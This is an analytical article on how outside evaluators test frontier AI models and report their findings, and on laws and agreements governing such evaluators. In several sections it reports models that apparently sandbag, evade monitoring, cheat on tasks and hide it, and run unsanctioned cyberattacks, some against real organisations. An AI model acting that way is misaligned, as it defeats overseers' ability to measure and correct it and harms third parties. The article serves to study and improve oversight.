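Refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging are the most dangerous problems for a claim that a model lacks an ability, because each can produce the low score that the developer wants to report. Sandbagging is the hardest to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it with a scenario in which the model understood that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but it might have done so because it recognised the test. Its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% when the task gave it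 no incentive to fail.

Apollo could find this out only because OpenAI let it read the reasoning, and such access may not be enough for newer models. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. An evaluator who finds no sign of sandbagging in such a model's reasoning should say so, but shouldn't conclude that the model wasn't sandbagging.

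### When the developer helps with the test

OpenAI argues that outside evaluators will often underestimate a developer's models if they work without the developer's advice. It calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure", because a harness that prevents a model from showing an ability doesn't measure that ability. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, and an outsider who didn't know this would have reported too low a score. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get a model's best performance and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex.

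The tests of GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills give this argument some support. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test in which the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The targets and budgets may have differed, so the gap between the results doesn't prove that Irregular lacked advice. But a reader who had only the outside result would have thought the model less dangerous than OpenAI did.

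A company that advises an evaluator on how to test its model can shape the test. How serious this is depends on which score the company wants. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had good reason to reveal the best settings. But if a dangerous-capability test determines whether a model needs costly safeguards, the developer benefits from a low score and may withhold its best technique. An outsider would have difficulty noticing the omission.

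Evaluators can accept a developer's help and still guard against bad advice. They can run the test once with their own harness and once with the developer's, and report both scores, as ARC Prize does. For a claim about what a model can do, the higher score should count, provided the successes are genuine. Bad advice can then waste an evaluator's time, but it can't lower the result below what the evaluator got without it.

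The evaluator should also ask for the developer's own best result on comparable tasks. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR in writing in 2025 that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The evaluator still has to take the developer's word for this, but a developer that gives such an assurance can no longer simply leave a higher score unmentioned.

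The evaluator's own tasks also need protection. If the developer can record them, it could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, and contaminate the next score. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. METR requires the same guarantee when it runs its private tasks on open-source models through outside providers.

### How much access developers have granted

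Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train the model on further data. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the internals and change them.

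Deeper access can reveal things that more prompting would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can see the token probabilities can calculate that answer's probability directly. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to "asking a machine whether it is safe" and says that deeper access helps in finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when a certain phrase appears.

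Charnock and colleagues combine depth with the information the developer shares to define three access levels:

- AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update.
- AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, might suit a significant jump in capability.
- AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a step change, or a release that depends on the result.

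In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, collected the terms that eight developers gave outside testers. Much of the information came from the developers' own answers to a survey. The table also includes the time limit for Anthropic that Charnock and colleagues reported.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release | Evaluators named |
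|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | A week at most | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version, early and final candidates | Two to three weeks | Nine, including METR |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, safety filters off | Three to five weeks | None |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks | None |
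| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version, no limit on queries | Not given | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

xAI reported the longest access, but it named no evaluators, so readers can't look up what they found. Google DeepMind didn't name its evaluators either, and its own staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. A week with a named evaluator who publishes may tell the public more than five weeks with an anonymous one.

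No developer in the table reported grey-box or white-box access, since Charnock and colleagues count even a helpful-only version as black-box. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was also black-box by that definition. METR had the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards, but OpenAI's list included neither token probabilities nor further training. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a narrower test by Gray Swan, on a version with safeguards on. That version is suitable for testing a claim about safeguards, but not for finding the limits of the model's abilities.

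Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a version without safeguards could help a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce these risks by using interfaces that keep the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and recording everything evaluators do. A developer that refuses deeper access should therefore have to explain why such measures wouldn't work.

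### When outside tests contradict the developer

At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model", based partly on a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI planted a second flag in the infrastructure surrounding very difficult hacking exercises, where a well-behaved model would leave it alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

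On 28 September, 25 days after the system card appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. The Next Web reported that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

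The two tests ranked the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI did not train Astra on its planted-flag test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and what the model learned there may not have carried over to the institute's simulations. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have attempted but failed to complete. These explanations have different implications for safety, and an evaluator could distinguish between them by counting attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

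OpenAI had already revised the card on 9 September to state that a rate of zero in its test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The institute's result was a concrete example of that limitation. But OpenAI did not mention the finding in any entry in the card's change log up to 29 September, so someone who read only the card would not have learned of it.

METR had anticipated part of this problem in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating and concealment reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behavior. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests and was also harder to monitor. A clean result from OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it would have been for an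 earlier model, though this doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything.

After the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, it could not properly test the final version, so it was unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Before testing safeguards, an evaluator should therefore ask for the right to repeat any successful attack on the corrected version.

Outside tests can also themselves cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. The agents had access to the open internet, some of their safety filters were off, and they had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

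The institute published a technical report and, on 1 October, an account of changes to its test security. OpenAI announced that it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices for high-risk testing. Stricter containment is a reasonable condition for access to a model without safeguards. Evaluators who join those talks can accept rules about networks and monitoring, but they should keep control of the tasks, the harness and the queries.

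## Stating in the report which role was played

A sound test is of little use to readers who can't tell which results came from it. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR did not specify which version of the model it had tested; OpenAI's system card was clearer on this. When a reader raised the omission, METR's Sato replied that the version was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that the report should have included this.

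### What to print for each finding

A reader needs six pieces of information to tell an evaluator from a relay. The table shows how they apply to METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What to print | What METR printed | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the finding | METR measured the time horizons; other benchmark scores came from OpenAI | Which benchmarks, and what the scores were |
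| What the evaluator checked, and how | METR ran its own tasks and scored the cheating in three ways | Whether METR checked any of OpenAI's scores |
| What it took on trust | OpenAI shared scores and internal incidents | Whether OpenAI shared all the relevant ones |
| Who could change the text | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | The exact terms of the agreement |
| What the developer had removed | Nothing that altered the conclusions or tone | Whether OpenAI asked for other cuts |
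| Model version and date | The final version and a "railfree" one | Which of the two produced the time horizons |

METR disclosed more than most evaluators do, and a few more sentences would have filled most of these gaps. An evaluator can state the approval terms once for the whole report, but the source, the checks and what was taken on trust can differ between findings, so they belong beside each finding.

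The version and date matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August, two months after METR's test, and judged that neither updated model reached its High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI alone made that judgment, but someone who looks up "GPT-5.6 Sol" in September could easily assume that METR's test covers the updated model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a better example. In two footnotes, METR identifies the version of Anthropic's report that it reviewed and limits the review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR also states that the review does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which is useful because readers might otherwise apply the reassurance to that model.

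### Three devices METR already uses

METR puts a "Note on independence" at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, where it discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. In a footnote, METR adds that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

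This is unusually frank, but the legal right to block conclusions is too important for a footnote. METR also doesn't say whether OpenAI asked for any cuts. For GPT-5, Sato did list the redactions, but in a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, where few readers of the report would look.

METR's Frontier Risk Report includes a "redaction summary statement" about what companies removed. In it, METR assures readers that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR uses a "qualified" statement when something important is missing, as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion. If evaluators agreed on standard wording, readers could compare reports quickly.

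However, readers can't tell from the statement how much the companies removed or what it was about. Information that didn't matter to METR's conclusions might matter a great deal to a reader with a different question, such as which company monitors its agents best. The statement also applies only to participating companies, so readers wouldn't learn from it that a company had withdrawn. Readers would learn more from a short list of redactions, with the general subject and reason for each, and the list wouldn't expose the secrets.

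Developers can make their redactions easier to assess. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It also promised to ask everyone who reviewed the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers can then look for the reviewers' answers, such as the one in METR's review.

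METR also marks the places where private correspondence with a developer influenced its judgment, as in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. These marks would be more useful if they also showed what kind of information METR had received. For example, results from Anthropic's scan of its training environments are better evidence than an assurance from staff that the scan had gone well. Labels such as "resolved by data" and "resolved by the developer's statement" would distinguish the two.

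### When evaluators and developers quote each other

Evaluators sometimes relay developers' figures, and developers often summarise evaluators' findings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR based its conclusion about automated AI research partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, and OpenAI then cited that conclusion as an external evaluation.

Pooling sources can hide this kind of overlap. In the executive summary of its Frontier Risk Report, METR introduces six "key facts" that draw on its own tests, information from the companies, system cards and other literature. The summary lists these sources but does not show which fact depends on which source.

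OpenAI summarised METR's findings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It labelled the passage as its own summary and linked to METR's report, which makes a comparison easy:

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, none of them robust | Not robust; no figures |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had run on the same harness | "Unusually high" |
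| Possible causes of cheating | The model's own tendencies, the prompts and the wording of tasks | Better instruction following and training for persistence, in OpenAI's view |
| Basis for the judgment on AI research | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities | Evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Not reached | Not mentioned |
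| Future models | Less visible misbehaviour could mean that models have learned to evade detection | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's approval of the text | Stated at the top | Not mentioned |

OpenAI also left out points in its own favour, namely METR's view that the model was below the Critical threshold and METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring. Leaving out the time horizons is defensible because METR trusted none of them, but without them readers can't see how far apart they were.

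The change in the basis for METR's judgment is more serious. METR relied partly on the long-term trend, which didn't come from OpenAI's tests of this model. OpenAI's summary omits the trend and mentions incident reports instead, but METR had used those to discuss the model's behaviour, not its capability. A reader of the summary would therefore think METR's conclusion depended more on OpenAI than it did. The summary also doesn't mention that OpenAI had approved METR's text.

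OpenAI's explanation of the cheating also changes the emphasis. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids, and a model that breaks a rule in its instructions is not following them better. But OpenAI introduces the explanation with "we believe", so a careful reader can tell that it isn't METR's.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI included the UK institute's caveat that its simulated networks were simpler than real ones. It also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had run code on an external service during an impossible task and triggered a security alert at the institute.

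OpenAI's account of the virology tests is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio reported a best score of 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two sets of questions relate, so it's unclear whether the similar scores count as a replication. It also doesn't say which of the three versions SecureBio tested scored 53.5%. Developers could avoid such problems by printing the evaluator's own summary, or at least letting the evaluator correct the developer's summary before publication.

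### How a self-reported figure comes to look confirmed

The GPT-5.6 card also gives a rate of misbehaviour whose meaning changed in press coverage. To estimate it, OpenAI took the openings of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol then continued each session, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's automated monitor graded the last turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

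The simulation was imperfect. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from a pair, the model picked the simulated one 42% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. OpenAI also cautioned that the results were mainly a signal about risks inside the company, not a direct measure of safety in public use.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* took a rate of 0.00251 from OpenAI's chart, described it as a proportion of "real coding tasks", and invited readers to imagine 1 in 400 tasks ending badly. The arithmetic is right, but the rate came from simulated last turns rather than real tasks, and the article didn't mention that OpenAI's own monitor had graded them. One of the article's two examples of such behaviour, inventing research results, isn't among OpenAI's examples for level 3, though OpenAI had seen it elsewhere.

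Transformer attributed the rate of serious misbehaviour, 1 in every 400 tasks, to OpenAI. But the headline and first half of the article are about METR's outside test, so someone repeating the figure from memory could easily misreport OpenAI's estimate as a measurement by independent testers.

This kind of mistake happened with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its sabotage report that the model had knowingly given some support to chemical weapon development in tests. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* correctly attributed the finding to Anthropic. METR reviewed the sabotage report in March without repeating the tests. Foxxe Labs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* then credited METR's "independent evaluation" with identifying the same problem. Together, the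 two articles make it seem that METR independently confirmed the finding, when Anthropic alone had produced it.

In its review, METR summarises Anthropic's case before assessing it, which may have contributed to the error. A reviewer can reduce the risk by naming the developer in every sentence that repeats one of its findings, even if this makes the summary repetitive.

News coverage can also drop qualifications from genuine outside findings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* kept METR's warning that none of its time horizons was reliable. But it said the model had the highest cheating rate of all publicly tested models, whereas METR had compared only the public models it had run on one harness. Transformer's subheading extended the claim to every model METR had tested. That would include companies' internal models, which METR had also tested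 that spring but had not included in the comparison.

Evaluators can make a result harder to misquote by putting its source and main limitation in the same sentence as the number. For example, they could write "In OpenAI's simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.25% of final turns" instead of giving 0.25% alone, with the explanation two paragraphs earlier.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, which cover:

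- the danger that the test is meant to measure
- how the developer or evaluator built and scored it
- elicitation, including the exact model version
- the model's results, with their uncertainty
- a human baseline or another comparison
- how the results led to the conclusions

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original paper. METR's report would therefore lose points for not naming the GPT-5 version, even though OpenAI's system card named it.

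STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not of the test, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for others to see the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues give outsiders two roles. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can still earn the points by showing them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishing that party's statement about them. When a developer hires outside evaluators, the evaluators should complete the parts of the report they know best, such as how they built the test.

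But STREAM's summary checklist doesn't cover who ran the test or whether the developer could change an evaluator's text. A developer could answer every question and still leave readers unsure whether the developer or an outsider tested the model. The six items above therefore need to be added to the checklist. The outsider's statement about withheld details also needs its own label, because someone who has only read a description of the elicitation has reviewed it without testing it.

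In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements and invited the companies to respond. All three had helped to write STREAM.

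Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. For instance, none included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report.

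OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used SecureBio's preferred scoring and printed the experts' scores alongside the model's.

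Reed and colleagues chose three reports that were among the most detailed, so the average report in spring 2025 was probably worse. Their results are also too old to describe current practice, and they had the impression that reporting had improved over time.

### What the international institutes advise

Government evaluators from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, after a network meeting, UK AISI listed the question of what evaluators should share as still open. In July the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this guidance mainly covers choosing benchmarks, eliciting capabilities, and running and comparing tests.

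The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default in a companion post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It recommends that evaluators at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

The institute wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose to what extent people checked any automated scoring.

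It gives three reasons to withhold material. Some test questions contain dangerous information, some results would show attackers how to defeat safeguards, and a published test may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can still describe how they built and validated a secret test, and can give sensitive details to governments or the developer. Commercial secrecy is not among the three reasons, although developers often cite it. An evaluator who removes text on commercial grounds should say so, so that readers don't assume the text was dangerous.

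The brief advice on conflicts of interest is that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. It doesn't mention publication approval, so an evaluator could follow it by writing "we worked in partnership with the developer", and readers would learn almost nothing about who controlled the text.

### One result in five wordings

Suppose a developer reports that version 3.1 of its model solved 18 of 150 network-intrusion tasks, or 12%, and that its danger threshold is 30% (all numbers are invented). The outside evaluator's report should depend on the work the evaluator did.

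| Role | What the outsider can write |
|---|---|
| Relay | "The developer reports that version 3.1 solved 18 of 150 tasks (12%). We have not checked this figure." |
| Review | "We read the developer's test plan and scoring rules and put 11 questions to its staff. We found no fault that would explain a low score. We saw no transcripts and did not run the model." |
| Re-analysis | "The developer gave us 150 transcripts. We scored them again by its rules and counted 20 successes (13%), two more than it reported. We relied on the developer for the model version and the completeness of the transcripts." |
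| Replication | "On 3 and 4 March we ran the developer's 150 tasks on version 3.1, using its harness and scoring rules. The model solved 21 (14%; 95% confidence interval 9% to 20%). We did not examine whether the tasks represent real attacks or whether a better harness would raise the score." |
| Own-method test | "From 3 to 21 March we ran 80 intrusion tasks of our own on version 3.1, with our own harness and scoring. The model solved 14 (17.5%; 95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). Its score was still rising at our largest budget, so this is a lower bound. The developer's 30% threshold applies to its tasks, not ours." |

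Each version also needs to say who controlled the text, for example, "The developer could correct factual errors but could not block publication." An outsider who did more than one kind of work should include a separate statement for each, because replicating one test doesn't strengthen a figure the outsider only repeated from another test.

"Independently verified" would be too vague an ending for any of the five versions, even though every score in the table is below 30%. It could mean that the outsider read a document, recounted some marks or spent three weeks attacking the model. It also leaves unclear whether the outsider confirmed the 12% score or the much broader claim that the model isn't dangerous.

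"Independently" is just as ambiguous. METR calls its work on GPT-5.6 Sol "an independent external evaluation", and METR is a separate organisation that ran its own tasks. But OpenAI had to approve the text, and the main conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's scores. A reader who saw only the word "independent" would probably assume neither was true.

The label "verified" can work when a published rule defines it, as the policy of IIHS, a car-safety institute, does for carmakers' own crash tests. AI evaluation has no comparable rule that evaluators generally follow. An evaluator with room for only one sentence can still write "we re-ran the developer's test on version 3.1 and got a similar score", which is much harder to misread than a claim of independent verification.

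## What laws and agreements require of outside evaluators

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for outside evaluators, but few of these rules concern testing. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must judge whether the developer followed its own published safety procedures, and can do so without running a model. None of the US laws discussed here requires developers to let outsiders test whether their models are dangerous. The closest thing to such a requirement is in a European code that developers sign voluntarily.

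### Five questions about each instrument

The table shows how each law or agreement stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Must the developer use an outsider? | What counts as independent? | Who chooses and pays? | May the outsider rely on the developer's tests? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Yes, with two exceptions | A qualified outsider, independent of the developer | Developer appoints | No, the outsider evaluates the model | Summaries, where necessary; full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
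| California SB 53 (in force) | No | Not defined | Developer | Yes | The developer's account of how far outsiders were involved |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | No | No operational or management dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control | Developer chooses and may pay market rates | Not settled | The state's criteria for designating evaluators |
| California AB 1405 (registration from January 2029) | No, but only registered auditors may do certain audits | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity | Developer chooses and may pay reasonable fees | Not prohibited | Details of the auditor; the audit report goes to the developer |
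| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Yes, every year | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Developer chooses and may pay | Yes | A summary and a redacted report |
| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | No | No audit duty to which a definition would apply | Developer | Yes | The developer's own disclosures |
| Anthropic's terms for METR (since October 2026) | Only by Anthropic's promise | No shares in Anthropic, no financial or operational dependence on it | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fees | Yes, but METR can look for its own evidence | METR's findings, with limited redactions |
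| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, by promise | Not defined | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing required; reports go to a board committee |

When a law or agreement leaves a question open, the developer and the evaluator have to settle it by contract. The developer usually has the stronger bargaining position because it controls access to the model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's use of third parties, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms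 that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

Illinois, like California, requires a large developer releasing a new model to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this report must be machine-readable. But a sentence such as "three outside organisations were involved" might satisfy the rule without making clear whether the outsiders tested the model or read a document about it. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the developer to include a statement of the evaluator's role.

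### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July. It requires companies to be audited if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The first audits are due from January 2028.

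The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Under SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

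The developer writes most of the standard it has to meet. Its framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but the developer sets the thresholds. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with modest commitments will therefore find it easier to pass an audit than one with ambitious commitments, which gives every company a reason to promise less.

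The audit covers the Act's whole section on frameworks, which also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to consider whether a claim such as "the model can't help build a weapon" is false. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor could probably settle the matter by reading the developer's test records.

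The independence rules restrict financial ties more than the choice of auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. SB 315 includes none of the reforms that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, such as random assignment of auditors and payment from a common pool.

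Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention access to the models, though an auditor could argue that a particular question requires it. To protect its secrets, a developer may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't keep notes will have a harder time defending a finding that the developer later disputes.

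Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. This is better than much current practice, because the developer can't suppress the report and readers will know roughly what is missing. But the developer's summary can still leave things out, as OpenAI's account of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol did.

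### Rules for auditors in California

California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, describes it as the first framework of its kind in the country for third-party assessments of AI safety risks (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). SB 813 doesn't require anyone to undergo such an assessment.

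The text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether a candidate reaches its conclusions free of the assessed company's control. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding. If somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers may therefore hire such an auditor voluntarily to strengthen their position in court.

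Audits under an earlier version of the bill could also include assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final definition covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page, marked as verified on 15 September, still describes a state AI commission that doesn't appear in the final text printed below it.

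AB 1405 uses the same narrow definition of an audit. From 2029, only auditors registered with the state may offer or conduct one. A test of whether a model can break into a network doesn't seem to fall under the definition, so an evaluator such as METR could probably run it without registering. For audits that do fall under it, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the most detailed independence rules of any of the laws:

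- Auditors may not evaluate a system or process that they materially designed, developed or operated for the company.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- Nobody may audit work for which they were materially responsible as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

The ban on auditing one's own work addresses the problem that arose when METR reviewed a report that Anthropic had revised in response to METR's criticisms. The rule might not have applied in that case, because commenting on a draft probably doesn't count as designing it. The employment rule was weakened from an earlier version, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor could start negotiating for a job the day after finishing the audit.

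AB 1405 also requires the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that nobody assessed, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years. These are good rules, but the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

### The European code

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring tests in which outside evaluators use their own methods. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose large-scale risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models, in addition to doing their own evaluations.

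A developer may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, although a developer may also fail to find one because it offers poor terms.

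Under the code, European regulators can learn what an outside evaluator found when testing a model, but the public may see only a summary. The Illinois law will give the public an auditor's report every year, though the report may not include new tests of any model.

### Compliance with a framework and the safety of a model

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examine reviews in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its safety framework. Illinois has made this kind of review compulsory. The researchers argue that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in matters such as who conducts the review, what information the reviewer considers and how much becomes public.

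A compliance reviewer and a tester would look at different things even if they started from the same rule. The rules in this table are invented.

| Rule in the developer's framework | What a compliance reviewer would check | What a tester would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Test every new model for cyberattack skills before release | Whether the developer ran the test, on which version and when | Whether the model does better with a stronger harness |
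| Add safeguards if the score reaches 25% | Whether the score reached 25% and what the company then did | Whether the safeguards withstand attack |
| Ask outside experts for advice | Whether the company asked them and recorded the advice | Whether the experts overlooked a danger |

Suppose a developer's test harness is broken, so a model that should have scored 40% scores 5%. The developer ran the test on time, recorded the score and correctly concluded from it that its framework required no extra safeguards. An auditor can truthfully report that the developer complied, although the model is well above the danger threshold. Conversely, a developer that forgets to test a weak model has broken its rules, but the model is harmless.

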